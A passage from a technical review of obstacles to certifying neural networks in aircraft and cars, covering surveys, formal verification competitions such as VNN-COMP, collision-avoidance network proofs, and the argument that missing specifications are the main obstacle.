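The last part of the survey asked for comments on the finding that the papers reported few transparency challenges but proposed the most solutions to them. Sixteen people replied. Eight said they had not expected this, seven agreed with it, and one did neither. Someone could be surprised by either half of the finding, so the near-even split does not show that respondents were closely divided between size and opacity.

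Respondents who agreed that the size of the state space was the most pressing challenge said this was because cars and trains operate in such varied surroundings. Others thought different challenges were more important, including robustness, requirements specification, uncertain sensor data and regulators' lack of knowledge about the technology. Three people named non-determinism, which freezing a network largely removes.

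Two comments address the dispute directly. A researcher in the car industry said that state-space explosion impedes rigorous testing and also makes transparency more of a problem, because a lack of transparency greatly limits analysability. On this view, the two obstacles depend on each other, as they do in the arguments themselves. An architect in the same industry did not expect size to be the main challenge, because any self-driving car would have to stay within "guard rails", much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. These would make opacity less of a problem too. A manager in aerospace similarly said that a wrong classification becomes a hazard and that the rest of the system must be ready for it.

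### Later reviews

Tambon and colleagues sorted the papers in their review, published between 2015 and September 2020, by topic. They did not rank the obstacles, but the papers listed in their appendix show where researchers put their effort:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Verification | 75 (39 on formal proof, 36 on testing) |
| Robustness | 45 |
| Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs | 37 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 24 |
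| Explainability | 14 |
| Whole certification schemes | 14 |

Explainability comes near the bottom, even though "black box" was one of the search terms. In the earlier papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed, transparency had attracted the most solutions. Part of the difference may come from labeling, since a proof could count as a remedy for opacity in one review and as verification in the other. Tambon and colleagues write that verification, their largest category, is hard because of a lack of formally stated properties, inputs with very many dimensions and an explosion of complexity. That category is therefore mainly about missing specifications and size. They also warn that a network may need to be larger to withstand deliberately altered inputs, which would make it harder to interpret.

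Industry experts gave their own list in a French white paper. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, wrote for DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable and explainable learning. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. They asked what properties a system with learned components would need before anyone could certify it, and arrived at seven main challenges:

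1. **Probabilistic assessment:** relating a model's measured error to safety targets such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.
2. **Resilience:** continuing to operate safely after a fault or error.
3. **Specifiability:** describing the intended function correctly and completely.
4. **Data quality and representativeness:** showing that the data are sound and reflect the conditions of use.
5. **Explainability:** making the model's behaviour understandable to people.
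6. **Robustness:** coping with abnormal or unknown inputs, and treating similar inputs alike.
7. **Verifiability:** showing that the component meets its requirements.

The numbers follow the order of development, not importance. Only opacity has its own entry, at number five. The size of the state space is a large part of the entry on verifiability, where Delseny and colleagues say that exhaustive testing is usually impossible and that it is extremely hard to sort images into classes that one test could represent.

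In their view, an applicant's model could remain a "black box" if neither the safety assessment nor the component's specification calls for explainability. A complete formal proof of the top-level requirements might also let a developer relax some of the earlier steps. But they had hoped to trace how each mistake a developer might make during training would affect the safety of the finished system, and found this intractable because training is so opaque and complex.

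These reviews, together with the Air Force, NASA and aviation-industry studies described earlier, do not agree on an order:

| Source | What it puts first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues, challenges in papers | Size | 6 of 21 reported challenges |
| Borg and colleagues, solutions in papers | Opacity | The most frequent target of solutions |
| Borg and colleagues, survey | Robustness | Highest median importance |
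| Clark and colleagues, for the Air Force | Size | First on a list of four problems, with no explicit ranking |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, for NASA | Lack of a specification | Described as the hardest of four problems |
| SAE International and EUROCAE | Opacity | Two of three gaps in existing standards, with no explicit ranking |
| Tambon and colleagues | No obstacle | Papers sorted by topic |
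| Delseny and colleagues | No obstacle | Challenges listed in order of development |

Much of the disagreement comes from the lists answering different questions. The NASA study and the aviation committee assessed learned components against existing standards, while the Air Force was concerned with autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings, where the number of possible situations is the more obvious difficulty.

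### Black boxes that authorities already accept

Delseny and colleagues also looked for certified technology that resembles machine learning, which may be a better guide than a ranking. One example is the modern commercial processor, which is so complex that an aircraft manufacturer has to treat it partly as a black box, and which has far too many internal states to test. Authorities accept these processors anyway because applicants can point to long and widespread use and a falling rate of newly discovered faults. A processor also has a precisely defined instruction set, and testing the software that runs on it also tests the processor.

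A component can therefore be approved even if it is opaque to the applicant and has a huge state space. Delseny and colleagues doubt that the same approach would work for learned components. A network built for one task will not have a processor's billions of hours of use in phones and home appliances, and its operating conditions may vary far more than a processor's instructions. Also, although a processor is opaque to the company that buys it, its manufacturer's engineers designed it from a specification, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a trained network's weights.

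## Proving properties of a network without understanding it

An assessor who can neither interpret a network's weights nor test every possible input may still be able to prove something about it. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a component satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. It tests both the opacity and the size arguments, because a successful proof covers every input in that range without anyone having to understand how the network works.

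### What a proof has to establish

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a region *D* of possible inputs, and a property that the output should have. The claim to prove is that *f*(*x*) has the property for every *x* in *D*. For the collision-avoidance networks, *D* might be every encounter in which the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the property might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict". A verification tool either proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in *D* whose output breaks the property), or runs out of time.

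An invented network with two neurons shows how this works. It steers an aircraft back to the middle of a taxiway. The input *x* is the aircraft's offset, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the output *y* is how hard to steer:

*a* = max(0, *x*)  
*b* = max(0, −*x*)  
*y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron in turn. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*, and *a* and *b* therefore each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2, which is above 1.5, so the proof fails.

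The property is still true, because *y* is the size of the offset and can't exceed 1. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent, even though *a* reaches 1 only at the right edge and *b* only at the left.

The engineer can recover the proof by splitting the first neuron into two cases, on (passing its sum through) and off (outputting zero):

| Case | *x* | *a* | *b* | *y* |
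|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron on | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| First neuron off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases *y* is at most 1, and the cases cover all of *D*, so the property holds.

Current tools often avoid the split by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, *a* never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and *b* never rises above (−*x* + 1)/2. The two lines add up to 1 wherever the aircraft is, which proves the property in one step. In larger networks these bounds are looser, so the tool still has to split.

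### Why the work can explode

Once a tool has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is a weighted sum and its highest output is easy to calculate. But considering both states of a neuron doubles the number of cases, so *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Tools usually need far fewer. Some neurons stay on or stay off throughout *D*, so they need no split. In a strategy called branch and bound, the tool also recalculates its bounds after each split and stops splitting a branch once the bounds prove the property there. For a network with few inputs, the tool can divide *D* itself into smaller boxes. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a tiny colour photograph gives 2³⁰⁷².

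No known method avoids explosive growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of rectified linear units is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of difficult problems. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can be set to true or false so that every condition holds.

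A 3-SAT problem can be written as a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For the condition "A or B or not C", the neuron max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 if the condition fails, which happens only when C is true and A and B are false, and 0 otherwise. A network can have one such neuron for each condition and add up their outputs. The total can reach zero only if some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the total stays above zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

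This is a result about the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between verification tools. The contest included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems in much this way, with up to 100 variables and extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1. Three of the seven tools settled all 100. NP-completeness gives reason to expect that any tool will fail on some networks, but it does not identify which ones.

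### The collision-avoidance proofs

Katz and colleagues tested their method on the networks for ACAS Xu. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 rectified linear units in six layers. It gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest. The team checked ten properties, most of which applied to only some of the networks:

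| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead, moving away but slower: never advise "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
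| Six more properties, each on one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The proofs of the first property took 2.7 hours each on average, and the slowest proof of any property took about 50 hours. In each of the 35 counterexamples to the second property, a network scored "clear of conflict" worst when the other aircraft was far away and slow. This error would probably cause a needless turn rather than a collision, but it was still not what the engineers wanted, and finding it did not require anyone to read the network's weights.

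Later tools can check these properties quickly. The 2025 competition set 186 checks, including the first four properties on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Three tools each settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. In the 2026 competition, the tool PyRAT proved the first 45 in under three seconds each.

Ten properties are still far less than the full requirement, which is that the networks give the same advice as the original table. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 50 new monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks, which test whether an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, so a network can pass every check devised in 2017 and still fail a new kind.

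### What the tools can handle now

The 2026 contest had 3,373 checks in its main track, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of the checks concerned small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, while the organisers of some image problems had removed the cases that simple methods could solve. Results for individual problems, all from the winning tool, are more informative:

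| Task (year) | Inputs | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, ACAS Xu (2025) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (2026) | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (2026) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers (2026) | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs (2026) | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
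| Larger photographs, VGG-16 (2026) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, and the tool settled all 18 checks, though some of them allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but the tool failed to settle checks on them more often than on any other network in the table. They use operations that are more complicated than a rectified linear unit and harder to bound. The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for carmakers, since the tool proved no properties.

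Width has an effect of its own. For another set of problems, Kaulen trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in how many units each layer had. α,β-CROWN then had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 checks per network:

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps in 255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps in 255 | 134 | 132 |
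| TinyImageNet, 1 step in 255 | 236 | 401 |

The wider network was harder to verify in two pairs out of three. These networks were also unusually favourable cases, because Kaulen had trained them to be easy to verify, which lowers their accuracy. The standard network in the first row classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the tool could prove that its answer was both right and stable for 66%. In the second row the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, so a manufacturer may have to choose between a network that performs better and one that is easier to verify.

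### How little of the input space an image proof covers

The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have physical meanings, so an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters as a range of distances, angles and speeds. No range of pixel values describes "a pedestrian", so most proofs about image networks establish only local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of one labelled picture don't change the network's answer.

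Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they make up only a tiny fraction of the input space. If each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph may move up or down by one step, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, out of about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size. Most of the possible images are random noise, so the fraction makes the problem look worse than it is, but a second photograph taken a moment later will usually still fall outside the proof.

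One set of competition problems defines the permitted change as a camera movement. In 2026, the winning tool settled 99 of the 100 checks and proved 93 of them. The movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Covering a car's approach to one junction with regions of that size would take a vast number of proofs, each needing its own correctly labelled image.

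Researchers can replace a network's pixel inputs with a few numbers. They train a second network, called a generator, to draw the camera's view from those numbers, and attach it to the front of the network they want to check. In one competition problem, the combined network steers a taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The property to be proved is that the steering output stays close to a simple mathematical model. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 checks, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other.

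These proofs cover whole ranges of positions, which local robustness can't do. But they apply only to views that the generator can draw, and the generator is itself a learned component. If it never learned to draw a cloud's shadow across the centreline, the proof doesn't cover that case. Somebody would have to show that the generator's pictures include everything the real camera will capture, which brings back the original difficulty of the number of possible situations.

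### A trial with a regulator

EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace investigated these methods in a project called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA) and published their report in April 2023. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from a series of sensor readings. An airline could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of at fixed intervals.

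Collins also supplied three networks for this task to the verification competition, so other teams have been able to attempt similar checks. Each network takes between 400 and 800 numbers and has between 60,000 and 262,000 weights. There are three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** Changing a few readings by between 5% and 40% should not move the estimate too far.
- **Monotonicity.** If readings shift by 5% to 20% in a direction that indicates more wear, the estimate should not go up.
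- **If-then rules.** When the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in an expected range.

In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 checks, each producing 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. Collins describes checks of correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions. For that purpose, these results are more useful to an assessor than any neuron-coverage score. An engineer who knows how bearings wear can write a monotonicity rule without knowing anything about the weights, and a counterexample gives the exact readings that break it.

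The success has limits. The robustness and monotonicity checks apply only around chosen test points, and each robustness check lets 2 to 16 of several hundred readings vary. Another Collins network in the competition, with 1.2 million inputs, came with only six checks, and the leading tools found counterexamples to all six in both years.

### Whether to trust the verifier

Verification tools are programs with faults of their own. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect and more dangerous.

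In a 2025 competition, a tool called NNV reported that 190 of 200 robustness properties held for networks that classify small photographs. Under one of the competition's two scoring rules, the judges counted 19 of those results wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods, meant for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, against 123 for the overall winner. ACT may be better at this problem, but the problem's organisers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal tools that produce false proofs.

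Vibecheck was the runner-up in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It settled 3,108 checks, and the judges counted none of its answers as wrong. They counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, an established tool, and one from the winner. A certification authority would still want better grounds for trusting a verifier than a good score. Both competition reports propose the same long-term remedy, that tools should output each proof in a form that a separate checker can confirm. The checker could be a much simpler program, and an assessor would need to trust only the checker.

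### Rounding and the aircraft's computer

Most proofs treat a network as a formula over exact numbers, but a computer rounds after nearly every step, and the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep far more digits, but a network does thousands or millions of additions.

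Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples in the competition violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed the reference software and checked inputs with no tolerance. They admit that the verdict on an input very close to the boundary can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

The network that flies will also differ from the one that came out of training, because engineers have to translate it for an aircraft's processor. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, set out how to show that the translation is faithful. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguishes four levels of detail at which two versions can match:

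1. the same mathematical formula;
2. the same number format, including what happens when a value is too large for it;
3. the same order of elementary operations;
4. the same use of the hardware, so that every output is identical to the last bit.

Matching at the last level would be enough, but it is very hard to achieve because training software runs on very different machines and changes often. Valot and colleagues propose a margin instead. The error of the installed network can be no larger than the error of the trained network plus the biggest difference between their outputs. If the trained network's error is below the permitted limit, engineers can use the remaining margin to allow for rounding.

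They tried this on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The strictest of the designer's accuracy requirements left a margin of 0.008. They then compared each version with the original on 4,288 test samples:

| Number format | Largest difference | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
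| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

With 32-bit numbers, the difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the margin, so rounding seems manageable for a network of this kind. The same reasoning could extend a formal proof to the version installed on the aircraft. If a tool has proved that the exact output never exceeds 1.4, and the installed version never differs from it by more than 0.01, then the installed output never exceeds 1.41. But the difference must stay within that limit everywhere in *D*, and Valot and colleagues measured it only on samples. They leave a proof of the margin to future research.

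Special-purpose chips make the translation harder. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, worked on an accelerator that stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, a coarser format than any in the table. A network designed for 8 bits may work well, but engineers would need to verify that version rather than the original. The chip's standard compiler also transforms a network so many times that instructions are hard to trace back to the parts of the network they came from. The team, from Airbus and ONERA, wrote a replacement that saves the result of every step, and used it to run a small image network on simulators of the chip. This restores part of the traceability that aviation standards require, but only from the weights onward.

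### From one answer to a whole flight

The proofs described so far are open-loop, meaning they concern what a network outputs for a given input. Whether a collision-avoidance system prevents collisions depends on a long sequence of outputs, each of which changes the next input. Sasaki (2026), reporting on a sister competition, makes this distinction and covers the second kind of problem, called closed-loop.

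A closed-loop proof starts with a set of possible situations, calculates every advisory the network might give, works out where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats. Each round loosens the bounds, as in the two-neuron example, and the looseness accumulates. After enough rounds, the calculated set may include collisions that could never happen.

Researchers had been proving open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu family of networks for five years when Bak and Tran (2022) analysed early versions in closed loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* reports encounters that ended in collision, even though the analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and another aircraft that flies in a straight line.

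For systems with few variables, engineers can turn a closed-loop question into an open-loop one with a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. They prove that no state with an acceptable number breaks a safety rule, and that a system in such a state will still have an acceptable number one step later. A system that starts in an acceptable state therefore stays safe for as long as it runs. The 2025 competition included 12 checks of this kind, on control tasks with two to six variables. The winning tool proved six and found counterexamples to the other six. The proofs depend on the accuracy of the model of how the system moves, which the engineers build into the network before the check.

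### What proof does to the two arguments

The ACAS Xu results weaken the argument from opacity, because an engineer can prove in seconds that a property holds throughout a region too large to test exhaustively. Bloomfield and Rushby could fairly reply that this falls well short of near-complete understanding, because a tool checks only the properties that someone specifies. The closed-loop collisions support that reply. But the evidence missing in that case was a proof of the right property, and reading the weights would not have been an easier way to get it.

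The argument from size also needs revision, because those proofs succeeded even with about 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. The computation a proof requires depends on how many neurons can switch on or off within the region and how many inputs vary together. Both numbers tend to be large for a camera network, so engineers shrink the region until the proof is feasible, and then need more regions than they could list.

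Opacity still plays some part, because a network's form can make it hard to analyse. Li and Nguyen built a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that can switch. In 2025 the best verifier settled only 171 of the 220 checks in a set that included these rewritten networks. The inputs and the function had not changed, so the extra difficulty came entirely from how the network was built. By 2026 two tools could settle all 120 checks in a new version of the set, which suggests that better tools can overcome some of this difficulty. Better tools do not remove the need to specify the property to be proved, and nobody has yet written an adequate one for a pedestrian detector.

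## The case for missing specifications as the main obstacle

Some safety engineers consider the lack of a specification the main obstacle, ahead of both opacity and the size of the state space. Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument in 2022.

### Goodloe's argument

Engineers refine each requirement for conventional software until it becomes a precise relation between inputs and outputs: if condition ψ holds and the program runs, condition φ will hold when it finishes. Goodloe calls a requirement in this form an "actionable specification". The argument has five steps:

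1. Engineers assure a system by checking it against an actionable specification.
2. Nobody knows how to write one for perception tasks, such as recognising objects in images. Developers have only a large set of examples.
3. The examples do not define the right output for an input that is not among them.
4. Testing, proof and run-time monitoring therefore all lack something to check.
5. Nobody can therefore assure a perception component as thoroughly as conventional software.

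Goodloe illustrates the second step with a program that classifies photographs of birds. Its developers may have gigabytes of labelled pictures, but, Goodloe asks, "what exactly would constitute a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal?" A field guide's description would not help, because a program cannot check for a long, thin bill until it can recognise a bill.

Not every learned component lacks a specification. If a manufacturer trained a network to manage an aircraft's fuel because the network needed less computing power than the existing program, the existing requirements would still apply. But people often recommend machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify, so missing specifications are common.

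The case for opacity also depends on Goodloe's first step. It starts from the need to rule out harmful unintended behaviour, which engineers can identify only if they have said what they intend. An assessor who understood every weight in a camera network would know what it does with any image, but would still need a specification to compare that with.

### Testing without a right answer

Testers call any means of deciding whether an output is correct a test oracle. For flight code, the requirement serves as the oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as a situation in which checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. For a camera network, it is usually a person who labels each picture. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, lists three partial substitutes:

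- **Metamorphic relations** state how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, a photograph and its mirror image should contain the same number of pedestrians.
- **Cross-referencing** compares several networks trained for the same task, as Pei and colleagues did in DeepXplore. If they disagree, at least one is wrong.
- **Evaluation metrics** summarise performance on labelled examples, such as the percentage the network gets right.

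All three can miss serious faults. A network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the mirror-image relation, and networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

The fourth step of the argument is still too strong, because a statistical estimate requires right answers only for the images in the sample, not a general definition of a pedestrian. If people label 300,000 randomly chosen images and the network gets them all right, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one image in 100,000. Goodloe accepts that held-out examples can support a statistical argument, but points out that they cannot support the requirements-based testing that aviation uses. The lack of a specification therefore rules out requirements-based testing but still allows statistical testing, with its usual limits at high assurance levels.

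### Proof, monitoring and explanation

Goodloe writes local robustness, the property behind most proofs about image networks, as a formula. For a network *N*, a chosen picture *x₀* and a permitted change *δ*:

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x₀*‖ ≤ *δ*, *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x₀*)

Robustness can be specified without defining what a hummingbird is. It does not guarantee correct labels, since a classifier that labels every picture "cardinal" is perfectly robust. Goodloe thinks researchers keep verifying robustness because it is one of the few properties that anyone knows how to state. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence of its importance to safety.

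Missing specifications also limit run-time monitoring. A monitor can check whether an aircraft with a learned autopilot stays inside a boundary drawn on a map, but not whether a classifier has correctly identified a Persian cat.

Goodloe also doubts that explanations can make up for missing specifications, and considers three kinds. Accident investigators could use a recording of what led to each decision, and developers could use technical details to find faults, but Goodloe does not see how either would improve assurance. The third kind is for passengers, who might want to know why their car suddenly changed lanes several times and left the motorway. These explanations aim to increase trust, which people often misplace.

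Explanations are probably useful even without a complete specification. The National Academies describe a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. An engineer who learned this from an explanation could reject the classifier without being able to define a bear. However, finding no such fault would not show that the classifier was right.

### The gap between intention and specification

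Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the problem as a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. They give three causes: the system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable, it interacts in complex ways with people and other machines, and it takes over decisions from people but lacks their understanding of the context.

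Delseny and colleagues try to define "pedestrian" to show how hard it is to write the missing specifications. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary defines it as "human", which needs one too.

Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, including those in requirements for ordinary software. But with ordinary software, engineers can usually stop defining terms once they reach something an instrument measures. In the earlier spoiler example, "after touchdown" became "weight on the wheels", which a sensor reports as true or false. No sensor reports "pedestrian" this way, which is why developers want the network.

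Burton and Herd express the safety requirement for a learned model *M* as a contract. For every input *i*:

if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) must hold

Here *A* stands for the assumptions about operating conditions and sensors, and *G* for the guarantees about the output. One guarantee might be that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. No realistic model will always succeed, so the specification requires only a high enough probability of success, weighting each input by how often it occurs in use.

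The contract helps distinguish faults in the specification from faults in the model. Suppose a car fails to detect a wheelchair user. The specification is at fault if the guarantee covered only people on foot, but the model is at fault if the guarantee also covered wheelchair users. Better training against the same specification would fix only the model's fault.

The first cause of the semantic gap, complex surroundings, is closely related to the size of the state space. If a camera could produce only a small number of different images, people could label them all, and the list would be a complete specification. For example, a camera with 4 by 4 black or white pixels can produce 65,536 images, which one person could label in about 36 hours at two seconds each. A set of examples is inadequate as a specification only when there are too many inputs to label and no rule for the rest, so the argument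 from missing specifications depends on size, as the argument from opacity does.

### How far examples reach

Researchers who verify image networks often treat each labelled image as a specification for the images very close to it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on a standard collection of handwritten digits and found that the regions around the training images contained none of the test images. A region around the nearest training image of a 1 that is large enough to include a new handwritten 1 can also include an altered version of the training image that the network misreads as an 8, because the altered version is closer to the training image than the new 1 is.

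Geng and colleagues think describing the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming the task directly, so they propose using the network's own activity instead. For each digit, they record which neurons are on and which are off in nearly all the training examples, then try to prove that the network gives the same label to every input with that pattern. The patterns they verified covered up to 84% of the test images.

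This is a large improvement in coverage, but the specification comes from the network being tested. If the network has learned to treat some 7s as 1s, its pattern for 1 may include them. In one setting, 967 of the 980 test images of zero matched the pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. A proof that the network labels everything matching this pattern as zero would therefore prove that it mislabels those 20 images. A stricter setting reduced the 20 to one, but then only 775 of the zeros matched.

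### Four cases that separate the obstacles

In a camera network all three obstacles occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Four components with different combinations are more informative:

| Component | Inputs | Can people read it? | Is there a specification? | Could an authority certify it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight code | Too many to test | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to Level A | None |
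| Collision-avoidance network | Five numbers | No | Yes | Plausibly, under new rules | Opacity |
| Decision tree on camera images | Too many to test | Yes | No | No | Lack of a specification |
| Camera network | Too many to test | No | No | Not at high levels | All three |

**Ordinary flight code.** Authorities already approve it despite its huge input space.

A collision-avoidance network has a specification in the table it replaces, and engineers have proved several properties of such networks. Goodloe recommends starting with applications of this kind, since engineers already know how to build them conventionally. A specification also makes faults easier to find. In a check that Cofer (2023) describes, a collision-avoidance network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close one flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum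 distance. The engineers found this unintended behaviour without reading the weights. The remaining difficulty is mostly opacity, because the weights still do not trace to requirements.

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree that applies ten tests to each image, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than a certain value, has at most 1,024 endpoints, each with a label. Anybody can follow every path, and Delseny and colleagues note that the paths supply a full set of low-level requirements. One image for each endpoint would exercise the whole tree. The tree is therefore not opaque, and an assessor doesn't need to try every image, but the assessor still has no rule for deciding whether the labels are right.

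The decision-tree example is artificial. A tree that looks at ten of an image's three million numbers would be useless, and an assessor could see that without a specification, because every leaf would include images both with and without pedestrians. A tree accurate enough to consider might have too many branches to read. The example shows that being able to read a component is not enough to certify it, but it is weaker evidence that the lack of a specification would block a good, readable pedestrian detector, since nobody has such a detector to submit.

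Making the camera network readable would leave an assessor in much the same position as with the tree. A perfect oracle would help more, because testers could then check millions of images automatically. But they would still be sampling, and proofs about large networks would still be difficult. No single remedy is enough, but a specification has to come first, because neither a proof nor a reading of the weights can establish correctness without one.

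### Statistical methods already in certified aircraft

Besides commercial processors, Delseny and colleagues compared learned models with two statistical techniques that authorities already accept.

A Kalman filter estimates an aircraft's position by predicting it from a model of motion, then correcting the prediction with noisy measurements. Like a learned model, it depends heavily on data, so checking the code is not enough to show that the estimates are good. Authorities accept Kalman filters for aircraft positioning under a dedicated standard, DO-229, which sets the type and number of tests. The standard relies on detailed knowledge of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere. Delseny and colleagues point out that following this example would require a separate standard for every learned function.

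The other technique estimates the longest time a program could take to run on a complex processor. Engineers use statistics because they cannot calculate the time exactly, but they also analyse the hardware and the software. Delseny and colleagues conclude that neither technique transfers easily to machine learning.

In all these cases, engineers can say exactly what the right answer is. An aircraft has a true position, a program takes a measurable time, and a processor has a defined instruction set. Authorities have accepted statistical methods and partly opaque components where such a specification existed, which supports Goodloe's argument. The support is limited because the engineers also had physical models or some knowledge of the internals, and either could explain the approval.

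### Specifying the data instead

The National Academies accept that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, and propose writing requirements for those examples. Designers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and state how much data the component needs for each one and how the data must vary. They could estimate how much more data they need to reach a target accuracy by training on increasing amounts and plotting the results. Several teams could write the requirements independently, and close agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound.

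Such a specification gives a developer and an authority something to agree on in advance, and aviation authorities already accept evidence about how software was developed. But it describes the data, not the network's behaviour, so it can't establish whether the output for a new image is right. The National Academies say that the examples will always be incomplete and that safety depends on the network behaving sensibly between them. They also find that nobody can check before deployment whether the data vary in every way that matters. Data requirements can therefore replace a specification of behaviour where an authority will accept a measured error rate, but not where it wants assurance about every input. EASA's data-quality objectives are a more detailed attempt to specify the data.

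### Licensing a network like a pilot

Nobody has a specification for a human pilot or driver either. Authorities license pilots and drivers after an examination, although they cannot read people's brains or test them in every situation. Some people have proposed using the same approach to license learned components that replace people.

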